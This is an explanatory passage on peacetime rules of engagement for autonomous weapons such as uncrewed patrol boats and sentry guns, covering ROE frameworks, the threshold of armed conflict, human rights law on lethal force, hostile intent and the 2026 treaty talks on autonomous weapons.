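# Rules of engagement for autonomous military systems short of armed conflict

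## What rules of engagement are, and what "short of armed conflict" means

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that set out when, where, how and against whom the military may use force or take steps that could provoke another party. They apply in war and also on patrol, escort and border duty in peacetime, when force is usually lawful only in self-defence or for a narrow assigned task. ROE are written for people, and many require them to judge what someone else is doing and why, so the rules are hard to apply to weapons that can select and engage targets without further input from an operator.

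Suppose a coastal state posts an armed, uncrewed patrol boat to guard a strait in peacetime. An officer ashore watches its cameras and radar. Two nautical miles away, an unidentified fast boat leaves the shipping lane and turns towards the patrol boat at 35 knots. If the patrol boat holds its position, the fast boat will reach it in under three and a half minutes. The fast boat may be carrying a smuggler, an inattentive angler or a foreign naval crew testing for a reaction, or it may be a drone full of explosives. The patrol boat could hail it, move away, track it with radar, fire across its bow or fire into it. Which of these the patrol boat is allowed to do depends on orders written beforehand and on whether the coastal state is in an armed conflict with whoever sent the fast boat.

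### Law, policy and operational need

The official US definition of ROE is narrower than NATO's, and the difference matters for the strait. The US definition concerns when US forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement with other forces encountered", according to *Rules of Engagement*, a handbook chapter for US military lawyers. NATO's definition, which the Dutch defence ministry lawyer Boddens Hosang (2021) quotes in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations*, covers force and also "actions which might be construed as provocative". NATO's is the better guide here because a patrol boat may never fire a shot but will act provocatively most weeks.

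ROE are based on law, policy and operational need. Law sets the outer limit, and policy narrows it further. A government may rule out certain targets or weapons to influence world opinion, or to avoid pushing an opponent into a "self-defence" response of its own. As an example of operational need, the American chapter describes a unit on exercise abroad that may use force only in self-defence, which reminds everyone that the unit is there to train.

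The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a public set of model rules written by four serving and retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, points out that ROE do not assign missions or give tactical instructions. A rule may permit disabling fire, for example, without specifying how many rounds to fire or which engine to aim at. On a crewed boat, the person in command decides these details using training and judgement, but for the uncrewed one, a planner or programmer may have to decide them weeks earlier. Boddens Hosang thinks the classic system can cope with autonomous weapons but may eventually have to move from operator-oriented rules towards weapon-specific ones.

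Governments are free to make ROE stricter than the law, for example by forbidding warning shots that the law would permit, but ROE cannot authorise force that the law prohibits. Cole and colleagues say explicitly that policy direction supplies no legal authority for force outside the law, though a casual reader could miss this because their compendium is a menu of rules, some very permissive. Rule 57D permits force, up to and including deadly force, against specified units that enter a specified area without permission. A government could choose that rule for the strait, fill in "any vessel" and "within 500 metres", and issue it correctly. If the fast boat then turned out to carry an angler who threatened nobody, the rule would not make the killing lawful.

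### How the rules reach a unit

The bottom layer of the American system is the Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The June 2005 edition replaced those of 1994 and 2000, and much of it is secret. It applies to all military operations abroad and to air and maritime defence at home. A companion set, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force, covers domestic land defence and domestic support to civil authorities. The Standing Rules of Engagement explain the right of self-defence, which unit commanders always keep, and set out how to add "supplemental measures" for a particular mission.

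Supplemental measures reserved for the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of a whole region or function) are generally permissive, meaning a weapon or tactic is off limits until one of these officials approves it. Lower commanders may adopt only restrictive measures. If no supplemental measures are in place, a commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, without asking first.

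The Sanremo scheme starts from the opposite default. If the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. Navigation is the exception, since ships need no rule to exercise passage rights or high-seas freedoms unless somebody wants to restrict them. An officer on loan to another navy can learn the difference in a briefing. But software built on the American assumption that unaddressed measures are usually permitted, and lent to a coalition that follows the Sanremo scheme, would systematically treat gaps in the orders as permission unless somebody had made the default explicit.

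In the Sanremo format, a commander whose unit needs more authority sends a request, higher authority replies with an authorisation, and an implementation message puts the rule into effect. Higher command can also issue a rule but retain it, so that it has no effect until a named commander releases it, either for a single case or for a set period, area or mission. In the strait, the force commander might grant warning shots outright and retain disabling fire. The unit would then have only three and a half minutes to ask for disabling fire. Commanders further down may tighten the rules they receive but may not loosen them.

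Few of the people who receive ROE read the full text. *Rules of Engagement*, a Cambridge textbook chapter with the same title as the American lawyers' one, reports that junior officers seldom see it. The chapter traces ROE to the Korean War and adds that they made little sense to fighting troops at first. Cole and colleagues recommend cards and briefings that summarise the main points. But a card relies on its reader to supply the context, and nobody aboard the patrol boat can do that.

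The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, published in the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies*, has the same purpose as the Sanremo volume and much the same intended uses: training, exercises, war games and real operations. Both are non-binding drafting aids for any state or coalition, whereas the American standing rules are orders. Both handbooks are also public, while almost all the reviewers of the Sanremo drafts believed that real ROE must stay classified. An outsider who wants to know what a patrol boat's rules might look like therefore has to work from these models, and cannot check how closely a given navy follows them.

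### The threshold of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, lets a force attack enemy combatants for their status alone. American ROE have a matching device, the declaration that a force is hostile. After that declaration, "the basis for engagement shifts from conduct to status", according to the American lawyers' *Rules of Engagement*. Short of armed conflict, the officer ashore may normally treat the people in the fast boat as targets only because of what they do.

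The threshold for armed conflict between states is low. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to declared wars and to any other armed conflict between their parties, but do not define "armed conflict". Most lawyers start from a 1995 decision in the case of Duško Tadić, in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. The tribunal set a higher threshold for fighting between a state and an armed group. The violence must be protracted and the group organised enough to sustain it, so riots and sporadic attacks do not qualify.

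Lawyers disagree about whether a single incident can start an armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, holds that even a minor skirmish between two states' forces can do so. It wants a captured sailor, for example, to have the rights of a prisoner of war at once, without a dispute over whether the fighting was serious enough. The International Law Association, a body of academic and practising lawyers, concluded in 2010 that armed conflict requires fighting of some intensity, which would exclude many naval and border clashes.

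The low threshold has a drawback, because the law that protects the prisoner also permits killing based on status. If the fast boat belongs to a foreign navy and one burst from the patrol boat is enough to create an armed conflict, that navy's other warships become military objectives under the law of armed conflict, though the United Nations Charter may still forbid attacking them. Under the higher threshold, the burst does not create an armed conflict, and both sides stay under the stricter peacetime rules. The ICRC's 2016 commentary softens its position by excluding force that results from a mistake and that the state does not endorse. This exception would presumably cover a software fault if the state promptly said it was one.

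Even a short fight with an armed group can be an armed conflict. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights treated a battle of about thirty hours at the La Tablada barracks in Argentina in 1989 as an armed conflict because the attackers had mounted a concerted military operation against the army.

Cole and colleagues write that a nation's political leadership generally decides how its forces will characterise a conflict, based on a legal analysis of the facts, and that allies may reach different answers about the same events. Unit commanders do not normally make this decision. It affects which rules a Sanremo set must contain. Every set must have rules on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings and the carrying of weapons. The drafters must add series 30, on attacking military objectives, and series 32, on neutrals, only in armed conflict. The patrol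 boat's software would therefore receive the legal character of the situation as a setting, and somebody would have to change that setting if the situation changed.

### What lies below the threshold

Militaries do much of their work short of armed conflict. The U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) lists naval presence, the interception of intruding aircraft, the interdiction of shipping and maritime warning zones among its measures for safeguarding national interests at sea. Cole and colleagues give three broad grounds for using force in peacetime: self-defence, law enforcement, and missions that a higher authority, such as a government or the UN Security Council, has specifically authorised.

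The legal basis for an operation varies with the task, and so do the ROE. An evacuation of civilians from a country in turmoil is fundamentally defensive, and the drafters of its ROE first ask whether the host state has consented. Drafters for a peace operation check whether a Security Council resolution permits "all necessary means" or limits the force to defending itself and designated others. Interdiction at sea means asserting jurisdiction over another state's ships, and governments differ on whether a ship's master can consent to a search. Border security tends to be police work, which some governments do not let their armed forces do. An evacuation or a peace operation can also take place during a war between other parties, so the type of task alone does not determine which law applies.

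### What makes a system autonomous

Designers can automate any of the patrol boat's functions and leave the rest to a person. The boat might steer itself and avoid collisions (navigation), pick a moving object out of the waves (detection), label that object a fishing vessel or a warship (identification), or aim and fire (engagement). Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025) also considers autonomy function by function, and uses "autonomous" only for an uncrewed system that, once activated, can detect, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

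The definition also depends on the human's role. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...". Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote this as the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* and note that it includes operator-supervised systems, which an operator can override. The patrol boat is therefore an autonomous weapon system if it can choose and fire on the stranger by itself, even if the officer has a stop button. However advanced its steering, it is not one if it has to wait for the officer to pick the fast boat and order fire.

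Lundgren and Wood object that the standard view is so broad that it covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades and even landmines. Britain's defence ministry used to define autonomy too narrowly, requiring that a system be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad view is more useful for ROE because it identifies cases where no person judges the particular target before the weapon fires.

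Diplomats have worked on a narrower term, "lethal autonomous weapon systems", in a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's running draft, already provided that a system stays within the term even if a human sets the parameters of its targets. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, with a definition that refers to engagement resulting in loss of life. According to a United Nations transcript from that month, the group distinguished between determining a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, and naming a class and letting the system choose within it. If the officer ashore sets a patrol boat to engage "any fast craft inside the zone", that is a class, so the boat would remain within the definition.

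In August the ICRC (2026) had called the draft definition "workable and principled", but it is less clear how much agreement there is on it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states made no firm commitment to rules in November. The convention regulates weapons in armed conflict, so a definition written for it is of limited help with a patrol boat in peacetime, especially one that would first use a siren or a jammer.

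American policy also leaves a gap for whoever writes the ROE to fill. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, published with commentary by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), requires anyone who authorises or operates such a system to follow the applicable ROE. Deveraux (2026) finds that the department's policy does not adequately cover how forces should employ lethal autonomous weapons, and proposes a framework of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

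### Acts that need permission though nobody fires

Most of the patrol boat's options for dealing with the stranger don't involve firing. Cole and colleagues also provide rules for these actions.

| Act | Sanremo series | What the drafter has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Entering disputed waters or a claimed security zone | 50, 58 | Which areas are open, and for what purpose |
| Closing on another vessel | 53 | The minimum distance, and whether finding out who it is justifies going nearer |
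| Aiming a weapon | 54 | In whose direction, if anyone's |
| Shadowing | 62 | Which forces the unit may follow |
| Using fire-control radar | 60, 63 | At whom, and whether it may serve as a warning |
| Jamming and other electronic warfare | 130 | Which measures, and against whom |

Fire-control radar, which tracks a target so that a weapon can hit it, shows why such acts need rules. Rule 60D permits a unit to switch it on as a warning, but the same handbook lists illuminating somebody with radar among the acts that may demonstrate hostile intent, the threat of an imminent attack. The fast boat's crew could therefore think the patrol boat is about to fire when it only means to warn them.

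Autonomy can therefore raise ROE problems even when an officer ashore has full control of the weapon and software only steers the vessel. A route planner might cut the corner of a disputed zone to save fuel, or a tracking routine might follow a foreign warship too closely. The ROE may have forbidden either action or reserved it for a senior commander. Definitions of autonomous weapons would not cover these cases because they are based on selecting and engaging targets.

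## The law on force outside armed conflict, applied to autonomous systems

Whoever writes ROE for the strait has to know what the law prohibits outside armed conflict. Two bodies of law matter most. The law on resort to force between states, most of which is in the United Nations Charter, governs what the coastal state may do to another state, and human rights law governs what it may do to the people in the fast boat. A single burst of gunfire can breach both, and complying with one is no defence under the other.

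### Force against another state

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council at once, and customary law requires its response to be necessary and proportionate.

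In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and it excluded a "mere frontier incident". On that view, a foreign crew could fire unlawfully at the patrol boat without giving the coastal state a right of self-defence under Article 51. The United States rejects the distinction and claims the right against any unlawful use of force. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack. Many navies also rely on a separate right of unit self-defence, although lawyers disagree about its source.

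A hull sensor can detect a hit but not how grave the incident is. That depends on whether the shot was a stray round, a local commander's rash decision or the start of a campaign, and the people who might find out are ashore.

### The law-enforcement standard

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on the subject, prohibits arbitrary deprivation of life. The European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone against unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. Courts and UN bodies have developed the law-enforcement standard from these provisions and from the UN's non-binding 1990 *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials*.

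Necessity means that the officer ashore may not use force if something milder would work. If the patrol boat can move out of the way, or follow the fast boat to a harbour where police can meet it, the officer may not fire. Proportionality also requires the officer to compare the harm that force would do with the harm it would prevent. Sinking a boat full of people to stop a cargo of untaxed cigarettes would fail this test even if nothing else could stop the cargo.

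Proportionality has a different meaning in the law of armed conflict, where commanders weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage and do not count the lives of enemy combatants. An engineer who installed a wartime targeting system's proportionality module in the patrol boat could therefore leave out the person whom the peacetime rule protects.

The *Basic Principles* require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it, unless the delay would endanger someone or obviously be pointless. Officers may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

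Intermediate steps come before that last resort. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described them for ships in 1999, in a case about Guinean officers who had fired on the *Saiga*, an oil tanker. The tribunal held that the officers should first have given a recognised signal to stop, then tried measures such as shots across the bow, and used force against the ship only if those failed and after a further warning. The *Saiga* was heavily laden and could do no more than ten knots, so the officers could have boarded it without much difficulty. TheyInstead fired live ammunition at it without giving any of the signals, and the tribunal found the force excessive.

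Software could run through this sequence faster than a crew could, so automation might help with the graduated-force part of the standard. But a warning only works if the other crew has time to understand it and turn away. Three and a half minutes is not long for an angler with a loud engine and the radio off, however quickly the patrol boat completes the sequence.

The standard also covers preparation. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who they wrongly believed were about to detonate a car bomb. In *McCann* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this but still found against the United Kingdom because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. If the patrol boat killed the angler, the coastal state could not escape responsibility by proving that the software had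 followed its instructions.

Governments disagree about where human rights treaties apply. The treaties clearly apply in the coastal state's territorial sea. The US government has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not bind it further out. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, disagrees and extends the right to life to people abroad whose lives a state's actions affect directly and foreseeably. A government that shares the US view can answer many objections to a weapon on the high seas by denying that the Covenant applies there, although customary law also prohibits arbitrary killing.

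### Status and conduct

In war, soldiers can lawfully be targeted because of their status, even while asleep in a barracks, unless they have surrendered or been disabled by wounds. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, calls this "categorical" targeting and finds some scope for autonomous weapons where the law allows such targeting. Under human rights law, a person's present conduct must justify the force, and Brehm considers the scope for autonomous weapons "extremely limited".

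Several European judgments concerning the buffer zone that has divided Cyprus since 1974 show that a person's status counts for little, even in a militarised area. In one case, a Cypriot guard had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. Brehm reads these cases as requiring the authorities to assess whether lethal force is absolutely necessary even when someone in a forbidden zone ignores a warning, may have a weapon or wears the other side's uniform.

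Those cues appeal to designers because sensors can detect them. Engineers at DoDAAM, the South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II gun turret, reportedly hoped to develop systems that could identify an enemy by uniform. In peacetime, such a system could at most identify people for the officer to watch, but it could not establish that they posed an imminent threat to life.

### One sentry on both sides of the threshold

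Suppose the coastal state also has a naval fuel depot on the shore, behind a fenced strip of empty ground. A tower holds a machine gun with a heat-sensing camera and a loudspeaker. Once a guard switches it on, the gun fires at anything in the strip that matches its target list. The table compares what the list could lawfully include in peacetime and during an armed conflict with a neighbouring state.

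| In the strip | During the armed conflict | In peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier from the neighbouring state, rifle slung | A target, unless surrendering or out of action | Not a target; guards may challenge and detain |
| An armoured vehicle from the neighbouring state | A target | Not a target unless attacking or about to attack |
| A civilian climbing in to steal fuel | Not a target | Not a target |
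| A soldier from the neighbouring state aiming at a guard | A target | A target only if nothing milder would save the guard |
| A mortar round in flight | A target | A target, with care for people under the debris |

In peacetime, the armoured vehicle and the soldier with the slung rifle are no longer lawful targets. The vehicle is the kind of target a machine recognises best, because of its distinctive shape and heat signature. The sentry gun could still lawfully fire on the soldier aiming at a guard, but only if milder measures would fail, and it would have to distinguish a person taking aim from one using binoculars. If the gun has replaced the guards, there may be nobody in the strip for an intruder to endanger. Brehm points out that removing personnel from danger also removes a main justification for deadly force.

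Supporters of such guns say that the ground is empty, so anyone who enters can be presumed hostile. Their usual example is the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. An engineer at Samsung, which developed a sentry gun for the zone, said, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." But a North Korean soldier walked across the zone in June 2015 to defect, and at least one South Korean civilian has crossed it too.

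East Germany's former border commander made much the same case for the mines on the border with West Germany. He told the UN Human Rights Committee that the mines lay in military exclusion zones behind high fences and warning signs, that everyone knew the danger, and that the purpose was to prevent a NATO attack. Some were fragmentation devices on the fence, triggered by trip-wires, and many people believed they were automatic guns.

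Former East German leaders made similar arguments before the European Court of Human Rights and lost. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001), the Court held that the mines and automatic-fire systems, together with orders to "annihilate border violators", flagrantly infringed human rights. Brehm notes that the Court assessed the devices only as part of a border regime that kept almost an entire population from leaving. The judgment therefore does not make every automatic weapon at a border unlawful, but a state cannot justify one merely by putting up fences and signs and calling the zone military.

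Even in wartime, the sentry could not do every guard job. At a prisoner-of-war camp, for instance, the standard commentary on the Third Geneva Convention rules out opening fire automatically, even when a prisoner crosses an established "death line". The ROE would therefore need separate settings for the task and the legal character of the situation.

Replacing the machine gun with pepper spray would save lives but would not remove the legal problem. In 2004 the US Air Force described a patrol robot called Scout that pepper-sprayed an intruder who had refused a controller's commands. Intercepting someone interferes with their freedom of movement, and holding a person even very briefly can amount to detention, which gives the state further duties towards that person. Brehm concludes that a state must still carefully control how it uses milder weapons.

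### The argument that autonomous lethal force is unlawful

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, did much to bring policing into a debate on autonomous weapons that had been about war. In 2013 he asked the Human Rights Council whether letting a machine decide to kill was acceptable in principle, and argued that if it was not, technical competence could not justify it. His 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* called for national laws on police use of lethal force to meet international standards and urged the Council to stay engaged with autonomous weapons. In 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the rapporteur on freedom of assembly, recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control.

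The legal argument that runs through Heyns's and Brehm's work has four premises:

1. Outside armed conflict, a state may use lethal force only when this is unavoidable to protect life.
2. Someone must judge whether it is unavoidable on the facts of the particular case.
3. A machine cannot make that judgement.
4. The person who activated the machine did not make it either, because the relevant facts did not yet exist.

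If all four are true, nobody has made the judgement that the law requires, and a resulting death is an arbitrary deprivation of life.

The requirement to protect life concerns only the killing of people. Navies and armies already use close-in guns and active protection systems that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles and other projectiles. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, counts these systems as autonomous weapons and notes that human operators usually supervise them. Nobody dies when an interceptor hits a rocket, so the requirement does not apply to such a system unless debris falls on someone or the system mistakes a light aircraft for a rocket.

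By the same reasoning, the right to life would not prevent the patrol boat from destroying an explosive drone boat if the officer knew that nobody was aboard. In the strait, the officer does not know this. A state relying on the exception needs good evidence that the target is uncrewed, and even then the law on force between states may protect the craft if it belongs to a foreign navy.

The European Convention's wording allows lethal force to make an arrest or quell a riot, with no mention of a threat to life. The European Court has closed most of that gap by requiring a reasonable belief that the person poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, even if holding fire means the suspect gets away.

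*Paşa and Erkan Erol v Turkey* (2006) is a harder case for the argument that every use of force needs its own judgement. Security forces had laid anti-personnel mines around their station, and a boy, Erkan Erol, lost a leg after following his sheep into the minefield. The European Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the security forces and that the state had not deliberately endangered the boy. It found a violation because the fences, signs and warnings to villagers were "clearly insufficient" on what was the village's grazing land. Brehm infers that human rights law does not completely exclude automated killing zones. A state that could keep everyone out might be able to operate one lawfully, though the weapon would then have almost no targets.

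Sorting intruders more accurately would not be enough to make the minefield model lawful. As Brehm observes, everyone has a right to life, including the burglar and the fleeing convict, so a gun that reliably spared "innocent civilians" could still kill people unlawfully. The Court's judgment is also a weak precedent because it cited a treaty that did not exist at the time of the events.

The claim that a machine cannot judge necessity is the easiest of the four to dispute, because it depends on the state of the technology. Cameras may detect more than a frightened sentry, and a machine that does not need to protect itself can wait before firing. Two American military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, writing about war, have suggested that algorithms might one day measure doubt precisely and hold fire when it exceeds a set level. If they are right, a sentry gun could make fewer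 mistakes than human guards.

Fewer mistakes would be a strong argument for autonomous systems under the law of armed conflict, which tolerates some wrongful deaths if the attacker took proper precautions. It is a weaker argument under human rights law, which requires each killing to be necessary, however low the average error rate. Another version of the premise, which does not depend on technology, is that the duty to judge falls on human beings, so even a correct output from a machine would not discharge it. Brehm finds support for this in a Cyprus judgment in which the Court expected state agents to retain "the ability to assess all parameters" before they fire. But the Court was writing about soldiers with rifles and had no reason to consider whether software could make that assessment.

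Not all the institutions that have considered the matter go as far as Heyns. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the state but allows that the state could meet it. *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?* (Shany, 2024) examines the Committee's position in detail. Amnesty International (2024) regards the problems of using such weapons in law enforcement as "ultimately unresolvable". Human Rights Watch also objects on privacy grounds, because developing and training the systems would probably require mass surveillance.

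A person who activates a machine may be judging too early, depending on how long it then runs. Heyns objected that with algorithms the decision is made "in advance, on the basis of hypotheticals", before any emergency requires it. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti call this "pre-binding" and argue that it denies people the consideration owed to them in the circumstances that arise. Both criticisms apply to a guard who switches on the depot's gun at six in the morning and leaves it unattended.

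They fit less well in a case that Heyns also described, because a person has judged the particular situation and the machine only picks the moment to fire. A hostage-taker comes into view for a split second, too briefly for a human sniper to shoot. Police have already decided that only lethal force will save the hostage, and they program a weapon to fire when it recognises the hostage-taker's face. Brehm leaves this possibility open, provided the system runs within very narrow limits of time and space, under constant supervision, and cannot mistake a sibling for the target.

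On the water, the nearest equivalent would be an officer who watched the fast boat ignore a hail and a warning shot, saw armed people aboard preparing to attack a crowded ferry, and then authorized the gun to fire on that boat for the next ten seconds. A stop button on a gun that is already free to fire is not equivalent, because an officer who fails to press it may not have made any judgment. Brehm would require human agents to be personally engaged in every use of force outside hostilities.

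No court has had to choose between these positions. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The argument is persuasive against a gun like the depot's, which would wait for hours to kill people whom nobody had identified. But it extends the law on mines and rifle fire to autonomous weapons, and a government could reasonably dispute how far it applies when an officer has judged a particular threat a few seconds earlier.

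### What the treaty talks cover

A treaty could settle some of these questions, but the main negotiations are about war. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. It originally applied to armed conflicts between states. A 2001 amendment extended it to armed conflicts within states but expressly excluded riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The campaign group Mines Action Canada told delegates that the drafters did not envisage autonomous weapons on the battlefield or on borders, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

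The expert group's work has kept to that scope. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time. All of these limits would be useful in the strait. The draft does not mention human rights law or policing, but it does call for enough human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). That phrase is broad enough to include the right to life, but the draft gives no guidance on applying that right in peacetime ROE.

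The elements the group agreed on in September 2026 may not be legally binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations.

The ICRC's 2025 position paper recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and restricting all others, but it expressly excluded law enforcement and human rights law. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) went a little further. It warned that anti-personnel autonomous weapons, once developed, might spread to law enforcement, where their use "would likely be incompatible" with human rights law.

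The working paper also proposed banning the development or use of any such weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ban would clearly cover the depot's sentry gun. The Convention would still apply only to armed conflict, but a state that could not develop the gun for war would have trouble justifying one for peacetime. A second proposal would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Drafters had removed an earlier version of this limit. The new limit would not help in peacetime, when a foreign warship is usually just passing through.

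States decided what to do next at the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ran over into 21 November 2026. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Convention works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia maintained that existing law was adequate.

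*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the text still had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

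The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Other UN bodies could take up peacetime use. Heyns warned in 2016 that if the Human Rights Council did not deal with these weapons in domestic policing, nobody else would. The General Assembly is not confined to armed conflict and does not need consensus. On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the Geneva conference ended, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Such resolutions do not bind governments, so for now the coastal state's lawyers have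 to work from the Charter, the human rights treaties and court judgments about mines and rifles.

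## Hostile act and hostile intent, and whether a machine can recognise them

Short of armed conflict, most decisions to use force depend on whether somebody has attacked or is about to. American rules call an attack a "hostile act" and the threat of an imminent attack "hostile intent". Sensors can usually detect evidence of a hostile act, such as a muzzle flash or a hole in the hull. Judging hostile intent requires predicting what other people will do, and the officer ashore would have to make that prediction about the fast boat within three and a half minutes.

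### The American definitions

The 2005 Standing Rules of Engagement, excerpted in the American lawyers' *Rules of Engagement*, define a hostile act as "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. The definition also covers "force used directly to preclude or impede the mission and/or duties" of US forces, including the recovery of their personnel or of vital government property.

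Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same people and property. It also includes a threat of force to prevent or hinder the mission, but the word "imminent" does not appear in that part of the definition. If the fast boat's crew radioed that they would ram the patrol boat next week unless it left the strait, the threat could already count as hostile intent under a literal reading.

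People at any level of command may decide whether the use of force is imminent, and they must weigh everything their side knows at the time. Under the rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

When time and circumstances permit, the defending force should warn the other party and let it withdraw. The defenders may use heavier weapons than the attacker did, but the nature, duration and scope of their response should not exceed what is required. They may use force only while the hostile act or hostile intent continues.

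This wording is more than twenty years old but still matters. Just Security, a national security law site, dates the latest revision of the standing rules to 2005. In March, *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) called those rules the backbone of American practice, in response to an attack on ROE by Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War.

### Individual, unit and national self-defence

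Under the American rules, a hostile act or hostile intent can trigger any kind of self-defence, but different people hold the authority for each kind.

Individual self-defence belongs to the service member, although a unit commander may limit it for members of the unit. Unit self-defence is the commander's right and obligation to protect the unit, and it extends to other US forces nearby. National self-defence covers the country, its forces and, in some circumstances, its citizens, their property and American commercial assets. Unit commanders may exercise it only as higher authority has allowed. Collective self-defence protects designated foreign forces or civilians and needs approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense.

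Suppose the coastal state has copied these rules. If the fast boat is heading for the patrol boat, the officer would rely on unit self-defence, assuming that the unit may defend a boat with no one aboard. If it is heading for a tanker under the coastal state's flag, the officer may need delegated authority for national self-defence. If the tanker is foreign, the officer would need a minister's approval. The fast boat's course could differ by only a few degrees between these cases. Even if software correctly predicted an attack, it would also have to identify the intended target to determine which authority applied.

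### Narrower readings of imminence

NATO's definition is stricter. Corn (2016) points out in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the alliance's ROE document treats an attack as imminent when the need to defend is "manifest, instant, and overwhelming". The words come from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British troops burned in 1837 because it had been carrying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

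European governments also disagree with the United States about what hostile intent is. In *When Looks Could Kill*, Gaston (2017) compared American, French, German and British practice in Afghanistan using more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and outside observers. Afghanistan was an armed conflict, but soldiers there often relied on self-defence rules that also apply in peacetime.

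France, Germany and Britain base a soldier's right of self-defence on domestic criminal law, and all three take "imminent" to mean immediate. French law also requires the defender to identify the attacker, so French troops in Kosovo could not use self-defence against a violent, partly armed crowd in which they could not pick out an individual attacker. British law asks whether the defender honestly believed that force was necessary and whether the response was reasonable. Software has no beliefs, so a British court would presumably ask what the officer ashore believed and how much that belief depended on a label on a screen.

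These three governments can still authorise force against less immediate threats, but they treat it as offensive force that needs specific authority in the ROE. A British training presentation lists a rule permitting attacks on anyone who shows hostile intent "not constituting an imminent attack". To an American officer, "hostile intent" therefore means that self-defence already applies, while to a German officer it can describe a situation where self-defence does not yet apply. If an American sensor network labelled the fast boat as showing hostile intent and passed that label to a German ship, the German crew would need to know whose definition the network had used.

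### Hostile intent in Afghanistan

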